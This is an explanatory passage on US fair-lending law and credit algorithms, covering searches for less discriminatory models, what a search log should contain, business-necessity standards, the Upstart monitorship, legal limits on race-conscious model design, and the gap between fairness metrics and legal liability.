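If the lender wants to maximize the lowest ratio, it will choose C. But C creates a new disparity for women if the lender's threshold is 0.90, and A creates one for Hispanic applicants. Upstart's monitor would not recommend a model that introduced a new disparity for another group. That rule would leave only B, which helps Black applicants least. Each extra group gives the lender another reason to reject a candidate model, so the lender should choose its rule before seeing the results.

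### How a search can be made to fail

A lender that wants to keep its baseline model can run a search that is unlikely to find anything better. The easiest way is to try only small variations, such as hundreds of runs that each drop one variable. The lender can also refuse to give up any accuracy, as the former regulator said some companies did.

A firm can also miss a less discriminatory model by ending its search too early. FairPlay, a company that sells such searches to lenders, found no suitable alternatives in 100 attempts but did find some in 300, according to a news report cited in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. A lender that had stopped at 100 could truthfully have reported that it found nothing, though FairPlay has a commercial interest in longer searches.

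A lender can also hide a disparity through its choice of measurements. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes companies adding demographic groups to an analysis or removing them, or reporting only the fairness measures a model passes. For example, a lender could report the gap in average scores and leave out a much worse gap in approvals. It could also report results only for a favorable division of the data, as in the Boston mortgage example. Developers can do this by accident if they test many versions and remember only the best result.

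### What the log has to show

The number of models trained says little about the quality of a search. For an outsider to judge it, the log needs to contain:

- **A plan dated before the first run.** It should name the groups, the measures of disparity and accuracy, the accuracy the lender is willing to give up, and the rule for stopping.
- **The choices the lender varied and those it kept fixed.** If it tried only one type of model or one definition of default, it should explain why.
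- **Every candidate, including the failures.** Each entry needs results for every group in the plan.
- **The data used at each stage.** The lender should choose a model on one set of data and report its final results on another, with a range across several random divisions.
- **The reason for stopping.** This could be a calculation like the one by Hays and colleagues, a spent budget or a deadline, along with the name of the person who decided.
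- **The code, data versions and random seeds.** Without these, nobody else can reproduce the candidates.

*D-Hacking* also recommends recording all analyses and registering fairness tests in advance, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result later.

With such a log, an examiner or a plaintiff's expert can rerun a few candidates and then change something the lender kept fixed, such as the type of model. If that quickly produces a much fairer model that is just as accurate on new data, the lender will have to explain why it never tried that change.

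## When does a business reason justify keeping a disparity?

A lender can keep a model that disadvantages one group if the model meets a real business need and no fairer model would meet that need about as well. Almost any model that predicts default meets a real business need, so most disputes are about whether a fairer model would do about as well. No American court or agency has set a figure for how much accuracy a lender must give up to make a model fairer. Upstart and its monitor spent more than three years on this question without reaching agreement.

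### Three standards of justification

All three federal statutes require the defendant to justify a disparity, but the wording of the standard differs. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) compares them.

| Field | Standard | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | "job related" and "consistent with business necessity" (Title VII) | A validation study linking the test to job performance |
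| Housing, including mortgages | "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests" (HUD's 2013 rule) | Evidence that the practice advances the stated interest |
| Other credit | "meets a legitimate business need" (commentary to Regulation B, until July 21, 2026) | Evidence that the model or variable predicts repayment |

Employment has the most developed standard, because the 1978 federal guidelines describe what a validation study should contain. Credit has the least guidance. Regulation B never explained what counts as a legitimate need, and the banking agencies acknowledged in their 2009 examination manual that business necessity in lending had received very little authoritative interpretation.

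Relman Colfax noted in 2021 that some scholars would accept only the borrower's creditworthiness as a justification for unequal credit decisions. That limit would matter for a company like Upstart, whose model also predicts early repayment, because a borrower who repays early costs the lender interest but is not a bad credit risk.

### How close must an alternative come?

The old Regulation B commentary, quoted in full in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, allowed a disparity only if the business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Lenders could cite "as well" to argue that an alternative had to perform equally, while borrowers could cite "reasonably" to argue that a close match was enough.

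In employment law, courts have disagreed for decades about how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required alternatives to be "equally effective". Congress rejected that decision in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the ruling, but the law was already unclear then. Some courts still require an equally effective or equally valid alternative, while the EEOC has suggested that a comparably effective one is enough.

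In 2013, HUD declined to require that a less discriminatory alternative in housing be "equally effective", partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify. That reason is weaker for a credit model, whose accuracy can be measured. Still, a federal court in New York held in 2017 that a plaintiff under HUD's rule need only show that the alternative serves the defendant's interests. In 2021, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac warned that using a variable could be unlawful if it adds to a disparity and improves predictions "only marginally".

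Courts have also disagreed about whether cost can justify a disparity. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, an early employment case, a federal appeals court held that avoiding extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. Other courts have rejected alternatives because they were expensive, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. In its settlements with Honda and Toyota over dealer markups, the CFPB listed three alternative policies for each company, and each policy would have cost the lender some interest revenue. Because both companies settled, no court ruled on whether they had to accept that loss.

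### The reasons lenders give

Predictive accuracy is the most persuasive business reason for keeping a disparity, because a credit model exists to predict repayment. But evidence that a model is accurate only justifies using a model of that kind, and doesn't show that a slightly less accurate one would fail to meet the same need.

**Historical default rates.** Different default rates can explain some of a gap, but seldom all of it. An engineer told Black and colleagues that a lender could justify lower credit scores for Black applicants by pointing to their higher observed default rate. But suppose 12 percent of Black applicants and 6 percent of white applicants would default. A lender that could foresee every default would approve 88 percent of Black applicants and 94 percent of white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.94. The model in the running example approves 60 percent of Black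 applicants and 80 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Of every 100 Black applicants, it refuses at least 28 who would have repaid, compared with at least 14 of every 100 white applicants. Some of those refusals may be unavoidable, but a lender can't tell which ones from the default rates alone.

A forecast of losses in dollars is more useful than a change in AUC because it describes the business need directly, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about people the lender has never lent to. The lender has a strong case for rejecting an alternative model that would make a profitable loan program lose money, and a much weaker case if the alternative would reduce profit by 1 percent.

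**Industry custom.** Some lenders told the interviewers that a practice was standard in the industry and considered that reason enough not to look for other models. This is the weakest of the four reasons. The test in *Griggs* was whether a requirement was related to job performance, and a common requirement can fail it. Custom can also count against a lender if its competitors routinely accept small losses of accuracy to narrow a disparity.

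### What an accuracy score can miss

A model's accuracy score measures how well it predicts the outcomes in the lender's records, which may be biased. *The Legal Duty to Search* gives this as a reason to distrust a strict accuracy test.

Suppose a lender's collections staff are quicker to offer payment extensions to white borrowers who fall behind. The lender records 12 defaults among 100 Black borrowers, but 4 of the 12 would have caught up if they had received the same extensions. One model flags all 12 as bad risks, and another flags only the 8 who would have defaulted anyway. Judged against the records, the first model makes no mistakes and the second makes 4. If the staff had treated everyone alike, those results would have been reversed. A lender that chose the first model for its accuracy would be rejecting the fairer model for failing to predict the effects of the lender's own unequal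 treatment.

A reviewer can recalculate both models' accuracy using an outcome that staff have less influence over, such as the first missed payment. If the baseline model's advantage disappears, the lender should not rely on that advantage.

The records also leave out rejected applicants. Relman Colfax pointed out in 2022 that if an earlier model wrongly refused someone who would have repaid, that mistake never appears in the data. Developers then train and test new models on the same data, which makes the accuracy of both the baseline and any alternative less certain.

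Missing repayment data is most serious for the applicants in dispute. If an alternative model would approve 140 more Black applicants than the baseline, the lender probably has no repayment records for people like them. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default. Lending to the 140 would be profitable if fewer than one in six defaulted, but the lender doesn't know how many would. They could default more often than the alternative predicts, so the missing data isn't necessarily a reason to adopt it. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and recording how many repay.

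### How the Upstart monitorship began

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center published *Educational Redlining*, a report arguing that Upstart charged graduates of minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the findings. Five Democratic senators wrote to Upstart and other companies that month about their use of education data. In July, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund wrote to Upstart about their concerns over discrimination.

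The agreement the three parties signed on December 1, 2020 required the monitor to test whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, to look for less discriminatory alternatives "that maintain the Model's predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The parties later disagreed about what counted as maintaining predictiveness.

Relman Colfax led the monitoring team, which also included Sentrana, a technology company, and BLDS, a statistical consultancy now suing the CFPB. The team found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021, and Upstart's own figures showed the same for early 2022. The public reports don't give the exact ratio. Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving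 AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Those inequities may explain how the gap arose, but whether another model could narrow it is a separate question.

### The alternative the monitor found

Upstart judges its models by a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment. To calculate it, Upstart divides its loan data into several parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has tested the model on every part, then averages the results.

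The score varies from one part to another, so the average is uncertain. The monitor estimated its standard error at 10 points. If Upstart repeated the exercise with similar data, the new average would have about a 68 percent chance of falling within 10 points of the original and a 95 percent chance of falling within 20.

The monitor proposed treating an alternative model as accurate enough if its average error was within the 68 percent range. It chose this range over the wider one because the alternative's score is also uncertain, so a model near the edge of the wider range would be more likely to fall outside it in practice.

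It published results for two of the many alternatives it trained.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still; at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
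| Their annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |
| Accuracy in predicting default alone | Essentially the same | Worse, especially for high-risk borrowers |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. Model 4 was outside the 68 percent range, and it wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers but missed more defaulters. Upstart had replaced the baseline model by the time the analysis was finished, so the monitor instead recommended using its method on future models.

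Based on the profit figures, Upstart and its partners had different interests. Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so both alternatives would have increased its direct revenue. Its partners would have borne the lower returns and might have moved their money elsewhere. But the monitor calculated those returns assuming the baseline's predictions were correct, which favors the baseline. A check on loans from 2017 and early 2018 suggested that the baseline predicted too many defaults, so the extra borrowers might have been more profitable than forecast.

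The result for default alone may be the best argument for Model 2, because if a court accepted only creditworthiness as a justification, Upstart would have had little reason to prefer the baseline.

### Why Upstart and the monitor disagreed

The monitor reasoned that Upstart uses each model knowing that its performance will fall within a range, so any result in that range must be acceptable to the business. An alternative model likely to perform within the range should therefore be acceptable too. The monitor compared this to employment cases in which courts let employers treat nearly equal test scores as the same.

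Upstart thought this was the wrong comparison. When it considers a new model, it trains and tests both models on the same parts of the data and measures the difference between them, at least 15 times. This can reveal a small but consistent difference that the monitor's method would miss, even if each model's own results vary by more than that from one test to the next.

Upstart also argued that it depends on accuracy more than an ordinary bank does, because it has to attract money from lenders and investors who watch its predictions closely.

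The monitor replied that a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, it trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it was better on two of the five parts of the later data. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously because it had used data from as late as 2021 to choose the alternative's variables.

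Upstart had the better method for deciding whether one model is more accurate than another. The monitor was right that this doesn't settle whether the difference matters to the business, but its uncertainty range is also an imperfect measure of that, because the range depends on how much testing the lender does. With 15 parts instead of 5, the range would have shrunk from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have passed. The monitor, however, considered the smaller range too narrow.

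In its final report, Relman Colfax conceded that a court could side with Upstart and require an alternative model to match the baseline's accuracy. It thought a court was also likely to accept its own approach, and it did not rule out a court requiring lenders to accept a larger loss of accuracy than that approach did. It warned that if alternatives had to match the baseline, lenders would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model. Developers build the baseline to do well on the chosen accuracy measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse on it.

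The monitorship ended on March 27, 2024, without agreement on this point. Upstart had accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90. But it planned to use its newest search method only below 0.80, because of operating costs. It also proposed a special program with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, which the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse.

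In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), an Upstart executive said that the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, a claim the monitor had not verified. The monitor had also found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below its threshold for practical significance, but the executive said it had confirmed there were none.

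No court has settled the disagreement. The next such dispute over personal loans may arise under state law because of the 2026 change to Regulation B.

### How much accuracy will lenders give up?

The lenders described in interviews by Black and colleagues varied widely in their performance tolerance, the amount of accuracy they would give up for a smaller disparity. A former regulator said several companies tolerated no loss and defended this as necessary for profit. One outside specialist had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. A few lenders accepted a loss of 1 or 2 percent.

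Specialists objected to the strictest limits on performance loss because the same lenders tolerate larger losses from ordinary model decay. Relman Colfax described how a lender can be consistent. If the lender accepts a model whose KS is up to 5 percent lower on newer data than on its development data, it can apply the same limit to fairer alternatives.

The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose the lender in the running example finds an alternative that approves 79 percent of its 8,000 white applicants and 67 percent of its 2,000 Black applicants. It would approve 140 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white applicants than the baseline, raising the adverse impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.85. Its AUC is 0.742, compared with 0.745 for the baseline (95 percent interval, 0.738 to 0.752).

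| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of accuracy | 0.742 is less than 0.745 | Reject |
| Direct comparison, as at Upstart | The loss is 0.003; assume its 95% interval is 0.001 to 0.005 | Reject |
| Within the baseline's 95% range | 0.738 to 0.752 | Accept |
| Within the baseline's 68% range, as the monitor proposed | 0.7414 to 0.7486 | Accept, narrowly |
| Loss of no more than 1% of AUC | The minimum is 0.7376 | Accept |
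| Loss of no more than 1% of the Gini coefficient | The coefficient falls from 0.490 to 0.484, or 1.2% | Reject |

The Gini coefficient, another common measure of accuracy, equals twice the AUC minus one. It contains the same information, but a model that guesses at random has a Gini of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, so the same loss of accuracy looks about three times as large in percentage terms when measured by Gini. A lender that sets a tolerance of 1 percent without naming the measure can later decide whether a model passes by choosing which one to use.

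The uncertainty rule has a similar weakness. If the lender had four times as much test data, the 68 percent range would shrink to between 0.7432 and 0.7468, and the alternative would fail even though neither model had changed. The rule would therefore require small lenders to accept larger losses than large lenders, even though large lenders can usually absorb more.

A fixed tolerance for lost accuracy is easier to apply, provided the lender sets it before seeing the results and bases it on the loss the business can bear. It also needs a fixed baseline, because if each new model may be 0.4 percent less accurate than the last, five updates could reduce accuracy by about 2 percent.

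If the lender adopted this alternative, the ratio would still be below 0.90 and the approval gap would be 12 points. The lender would have to justify that gap too.

### Should companies have a legal duty to search?

Under the usual three-step test, the plaintiff has to find the less discriminatory alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for algorithms. If equally accurate but fairer models almost always exist, a company can't call its model "necessary" without having looked for one. The company has the data and the staff, and already compares many versions of a model during development. Most plaintiffs have none of these advantages. Even with the company's cooperation, Upstart's monitor needed most of two years for its search.

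They would require the defendant to show at the second step that it made a reasonable search before using the model. To do so, a company would need four procedures:

- collecting or estimating demographic data;
- measuring disparities before and after release;
- searching for alternatives and recording why it stopped;
- deciding when to adopt one.

A court would presume that a company without these procedures had failed in its duty. The plaintiff could still win at the third step by finding an alternative that the company missed.

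What counts as reasonable would depend on the company's resources, the available tools and the size of the disparity. At a minimum, a company would have to make any improvement that pays for itself, such as collecting extra data that makes the model both fairer and more accurate. It couldn't reject an alternative on the grounds that it had already spent money on the original model. Under the proposal, companies would have to adopt an alternative only if it is as accurate as the baseline. The authors think current law requires a broader definition of an alternative. The proposal would not have resolved the main disagreement at Upstart.

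Current law requires the plaintiff to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which is an objection to putting the burden on the company. Congress set this rule for employment in 1991, and HUD set it for housing in 2013 because it did not want to make either side "prove a negative". For most types of model, at least, a company can't prove that no fairer model exists.

The proposal partly avoids this problem, because a company can prove that it searched for alternatives without proving that none exist. It also has some basis in earlier law. In *Lorillard*, the court required employers to show that there was no acceptable alternative with a smaller racial impact. The 1978 guidelines made a reasonable search part of validating a test, and a federal appeals court put a similar burden on an employer in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* in 2006. A court could therefore adopt a duty to search, but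 most courts have followed the ordinary three-step test.

The proposal relied heavily on federal agencies, suggesting that the EEOC and the CFPB issue guidance and that HUD amend its rule, but all three have since moved to limit or abandon disparate impact. HUD's retreat could still help advocates of the duty in one respect. Its January 2026 proposal, described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026), would delete the regulation that makes plaintiffs in housing cases prove there is a less discriminatory alternative. Courts would then have to rely on their own precedents, which conflict. The Third Circuit, for example, once required defendants to show that no such alternative was available, but by 2011 was asking plaintiffs to identify one.

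## May data on race or sex be used to reduce a disparity?

An American lender may generally use data on race or sex to test a credit model, but not to decide whether an applicant gets a loan. Lawyers disagree about whether developers may use the data when they build the model and choose which version to use. A lender can't narrow a racial gap without recording or estimating applicants' race. But if it lets that information affect its decisions, it may commit disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact.

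Many lenders deal with this dilemma by keeping demographic data out of model development. One bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry didn't think they could use demographics to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) observes that researchers in algorithmic fairness often make a similar assumption, equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable. Under the law, disparate treatment means that the lender treated someone differently because of race, and some uses of the data don't do that.

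### Six uses of the data

One way to compare the techniques is to change only a new applicant's race and see whether the outcome changes. The table lists the techniques from lowest to highest legal risk.

| Use of the data | Effect of changing the applicant's race | Permissive view | Cautious view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap | None | Ordinary auditing | Lawful, but the results may become evidence |
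| Choosing among finished models | None | A design choice that applies to everyone alike | Suspect if the lender rejects a more accurate model because of race |
| Tuning settings to narrow the gap | None | Much the same as choosing among finished models | Race guides the design |
| Adding a disparity penalty to training | None | Lawful, because the finished model doesn't use race | A numerical weight for race, applied during training |
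| Using race as an input | The score can change | Perhaps lawful if it corrects a variable that misjudges one group | Disparate treatment |
| Setting separate cut-offs by group | The decision changes for anyone who scores between the cut-offs | Lawful only under a specific exception | Disparate treatment |

Tuning a model to reduce a disparity is hard to distinguish from choosing the fairest of several trained models. One lender might train a thousand models and pick the fairest, while another uses each result to decide which settings to try next, and both could end up with the same model. Lawyers at one engineer's company approved the second approach and were happy with "that level of arm's length." Other interviewees were also comfortable with it.

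A disparity penalty carries more risk because it can make a model reward a proxy. The discount-chain variable, for example, predicts default only through its link to group A. If group A has the lower approval rate, a penalty could lead the model to add points for shopping at the chain. Customers from both groups would get the points, but only because shopping there is linked to group A. The 2026 rule on intentional proxies covers attempts to help a group as well as to harm it, so a lender should repeat its proxy tests on any fairer model it considers.

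Using race as an input can make a model more accurate as well as fairer. A short credit history, for example, might signal risk in one group but mostly reflect recent immigration in another, and a model given each person's group could weigh it differently. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers an employer that uses race to counteract the disparity a race-blind algorithm would cause, and finds no clear answer in the law. A lender would find this harder to defend, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans race and sex discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction" and Regulation B generally forbids lenders even to ask about either.

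Separate cut-offs are the easiest technique to challenge. In the running example, a lower cut-off for Black applicants could close the 20-point gap in approvals. But any white applicant refused with a score between the two cut-offs could point to a Black applicant who got a loan with the same score. In 1991, Congress expressly banned separate cut-offs by race or sex for employment tests.

### Keeping race data from developers

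If developers never see data on race, the lender can show that developers didn't deliberately put race in the model. But if they can't see the disparity results either, a disparity is hard to fix. The testers reject a model, the developers guess at the cause and retrain it, and the testers check it again. One engineer described this to Black and colleagues as an inefficient "back and forth." Another wanted data scientists to work on fairness while building a model, but the testing staff took a very long time to agree even to discuss this. That engineer eventually left the company, partly for this reason.

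The fair lending team may also resist better methods. If it has always told regulators that its procedures meet every legal requirement, improving them can look like an admission that the old ones didn't.

The bank's limit on how many times developers can run a bias estimator is a compromise. Its lawyer worries that repeated runs could reveal applicants' race, which is realistic if the estimator gives precise figures. Suppose it reports an adverse impact ratio of 0.7500 for the running example, and a developer changes the model so that it refuses one more person. The ratio falls to 0.7494 if that person is Black and rises to 0.7501 if the person is white, so the developer can work out the person's race from the new figure.

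Rounding the ratio to two decimal places would give 0.75 in both cases, which would usually prevent this without limiting the number of runs. A limit also restricts legitimate searches, which can take hundreds of runs.

Some lenders are starting to let the development team test models for disparate impact. One lawyer described a process in which developers build the best-performing model they can, "draw a line," and only then run the analysis. This keeps race out of the baseline model, but the people who build any later version have seen the results. The lender therefore still needs a legal basis for using disparity to choose a model.

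### *Ricci* and the firefighters' exams

The leading case on the conflict between the two doctrines is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent of Black candidates and of Hispanic candidates. The results would have left no Black candidate eligible for the vacant posts at either rank. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

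The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that an employer can't take a race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Besides showing a gap in pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused to adopt an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

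New Haven discarded every candidate's test results, but the Court still found disparate treatment because the city did so in response to the racial disparity in those results. This supports the view that a lender can't reject a model because of its racial results. But the Court also wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

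A lender that replaces its model for future applicants is closer to the permitted case, because nobody loses an approval they have already earned. If the lender scored a month's applications, disliked the results by race and rescored the same people with another model before sending out offers, it would be much closer to what New Haven did.

### The argument for choosing a fairer model

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) argues that considering race while designing a model does not necessarily discriminate against white people. Scholars who assume otherwise try to justify race-aware design as affirmative action, which carries a heavy burden of proof. Kim argues that this approach wrongly treats the original algorithm as a neutral measure of merit and suggests that people who did well under it were entitled to keep their advantage.

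The alternative model from the previous section approves 140 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white applicants than the baseline. At least 80 white applicants could therefore say that the baseline would have approved them. On Kim's reasoning, they had no right to the baseline, which was one of many models the lender could have built. The alternative would also reject a Black applicant with the same record as any of those white applicants.

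In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the law does not forbid racial classifications in every context. She writes that many people assume it does, and that this assumption stops designers from making algorithms as fair and accurate as they could be.

*Stretching Human Laws* (2022) defends "disparate learning processes," which use data on protected traits such as race or sex to train a model but not to make decisions. It calls them a "Goldilocks" solution for employers and compares them to audits that the law already accepts. The comparison works well when the data is used to measure a gap or choose among finished models. It works less well when training includes a penalty for disparity, because the penalty changes how the model weighs each variable, which an auditor doesn't normally do.

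### The argument against

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, support fairness methods that take race into account but warn that courts will probably treat them as "algorithmic affirmative action." They describe a trend in university admissions cases toward anticlassification, the principle that any difference in treatment based on a protected characteristic is discriminatory. Courts had required universities to consider each applicant individually and barred them from giving race a fixed numerical weight, whatever the purpose. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave applicants from certain minority groups 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. An algorithm can hardly avoid using numerical weights, and a penalty for racial disparity includes one.

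*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) strengthened this argument. The Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered applicants' race in admissions. It also warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." An opponent of race-aware modeling could argue that the lender rejects a more accurate model only because of the race of the people it would approve, and picks another because that one approves more people of a particular race. On this view, the lender is still choosing based on race even if the final formula leaves race out.

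The Court did not interpret the credit statute, and the universities had considered each applicant's own race, which choosing among finished models does not involve. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* argues that the constitutional doctrine has two rules, one against treating people differently by race and another against governments intending to harm a group. A neutral policy that a government adopts to widen access seems to break neither rule, provided it isn't meant to harm anyone.

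Lower courts have given this position some support. In December 2023, the federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld a temporary plan that replaced the entrance exam for Boston's selective public schools with grades and ZIP codes, partly to increase diversity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The challengers lost largely because white and Asian students still received more than their share of places, so the ruling offers less support to a lender whose change left white applicants worse off than others.

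Fagan (2025) suggests that lawmakers could respond to the admissions decision by gradually developing limits on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy. That would at least give lenders a number to test against. Ho and Xiang looked instead to government contracting, where courts have long permitted explicit racial and gender preferences, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The Supreme Court still allows race-based remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. To use that reasoning, a lender would probably have to document its own past discrimination, which few lawyers would recommend.

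### What federal agencies have said

The CFPB addressed race-conscious model design indirectly in its 2026 rule. It worried that disparate impact liability led lenders to consider "how potential policies and procedures could affect protected classes" and to avoid policies that might widen access to credit. The quoted words cover an ordinary search for a fairer model, but the Bureau gave this concern as a reason for its reading of the Act and did not ban such searches.

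Opponents of the rule told the Bureau that the agency had given no examples of lenders improperly considering race to avoid liability. They also argued that credit differs from college admissions because applicants aren't competing for a fixed number of places. This argument only partly fits the alternative model above, which approves 60 more people overall but 80 fewer white applicants. The lender could lower its cut-off for everyone until it approved as many white applicants as before, but it would have to accept more defaults.

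The government has acted more directly against lending programs that use race openly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act exempts special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise probably be refused credit or get worse terms. Under the old Regulation B, a for-profit lender with a suitable written plan could require participants to have a characteristic in common, such as race. The 2026 rule ended this for race, color, national origin and sex, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. On August 25, 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement on these programs and told lenders not to rely on it (FHFA, 2026).

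Place (2026) reported in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks had already closed their programs. Lenders might abandon searches for fairer models just as quickly, although those searches don't make anyone's eligibility depend on race. The programs could return, because the lawsuit Rouzer announced in October challenges the rule's changes to three protections in Regulation B.

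The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued in federal court over New Jersey's disparate impact regulation, arguing that the surest way to avoid liability under it is to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It also objects to a provision under which an interest in diversity, or in wider access for underrepresented groups, can by itself justify a challenged practice. The argument that federal law forbids such choices is stronger when a lender sets racial targets than when it chooses between two models that don't use race.

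### A record of reducing a racial gap

Before July 2026, a lender could cite Regulation B to justify changing its credit card model to reduce a disparity. The regulation recognized disparate impact claims, so a memo showing that the lender had found and adopted a less discriminatory alternative was evidence of compliance. If the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is right that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow such claims, the same memo could help a rejected white applicant prove that the lender acted because of race.

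The change also weakens the defense available under *Ricci*. A lender accused of a race-based decision would want to argue, by analogy with that case, that it had strong evidence it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It can still argue this for a mortgage, but the argument is harder to make for a credit card. For either product, the lender would need more than an approval ratio of 0.75. It would also need evidence from the second or third step, which a good log of alternatives could provide.

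Employment discrimination claims by white plaintiffs have also become easier to pursue since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The Supreme Court held unanimously that Title VII does not require members of a majority group to meet a higher standard of proof. The ruling does not interpret the credit statute, but it makes a higher standard harder to defend in credit cases.

The wording of the lender's reasons matters more as a result. Compare two invented entries for the same model:

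- "We selected Model B to bring Black approvals up to 90 percent of the white rate."
- "Model B is within the accuracy tolerance we set in March. It doesn't use race, passes our proxy tests, and refuses fewer applicants who would have repaid."

The first sounds like a racial target. The second gives reasons that would apply to any group, but it would be misleading if the lender had been pursuing that target. A plaintiff who found emails about the target could use the discrepancy to argue that the lender had hidden its motive. The lender should record honestly that the disparity prompted the search, why it thought the baseline might be unlawful, and which law it was applying.

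A lender's defense also depends on when it changed the model. A lender that adopted a fairer model in 2024 may be able to claim the Act's protection for good-faith conformity with an official rule, because Regulation B then recognized the effects test. That protection would be less certain if the lender had used race in training, which the regulation never clearly authorized. A lender that changed a card model in December 2026 would instead have to rely on another law or argue that its choice was not disparate treatment.

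## Why can a model pass a fairness metric and still fail in law?

A fairness metric compares one statistic, such as the approval rate, between groups. A court also considers what caused a difference, whether the lender had a good reason for it, and whether another model would have avoided it. A lender can therefore lose a disparate impact case over a model that scores perfectly on a well-known metric. A lender that forces the numbers to match may also commit disparate treatment, even if its original model was defensible.

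### Three families of metric

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, reduces them to three basic types. For a credit model and two groups of applicants, A and B, they are:

- **Equal selection rates.** The lender approves the same share of each group: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).
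- **Equal error rates.** Among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group: P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B). The same must hold among people who would default.
- **Calibration.** A score means the same risk in every group. If the model gives people a default risk of r, then a share r of them default: P(default | score r, A) = P(default | score r, B) = r.

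According to the textbook, some researchers call equal selection rates "disparate impact". A data scientist who reports no disparate impact may therefore mean only that approval rates match, while a lawyer would mean that a disparate impact claim should fail.

### One model, different verdicts

In the running example, 8,000 white and 2,000 Black people apply for a loan. Suppose the model sorts them into low-risk applicants, who default 5 percent of the time, and high-risk applicants, who default 30 percent of the time, regardless of race. It rates 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants as low-risk, and the lender approves only those.

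| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 7,200 | 1,700 |
| Approved, all applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 84% | 67% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 40% | 20% |
| Default rate, low-risk applicants | 5% | 5% |
| Default rate, high-risk applicants | 30% | 30% |

The model is perfectly calibrated but fails the other two tests. It rejects about a third of Black applicants who would repay, compared with about a sixth of white applicants who would.

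A real lender could not fill in the whole table because it learns whether people repay only if it approves them. If it calculated error rates from those records alone, it would get an approval rate of 100 percent for good borrowers in both groups.

Calibration is often the easiest test to pass. According to the textbook, ordinary training tends to produce it. A good calibration result may therefore show little more than competent model building. In the textbook's example, a random forest predicted income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, although nobody had adjusted the model for fairness.

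### Why the metrics conflict

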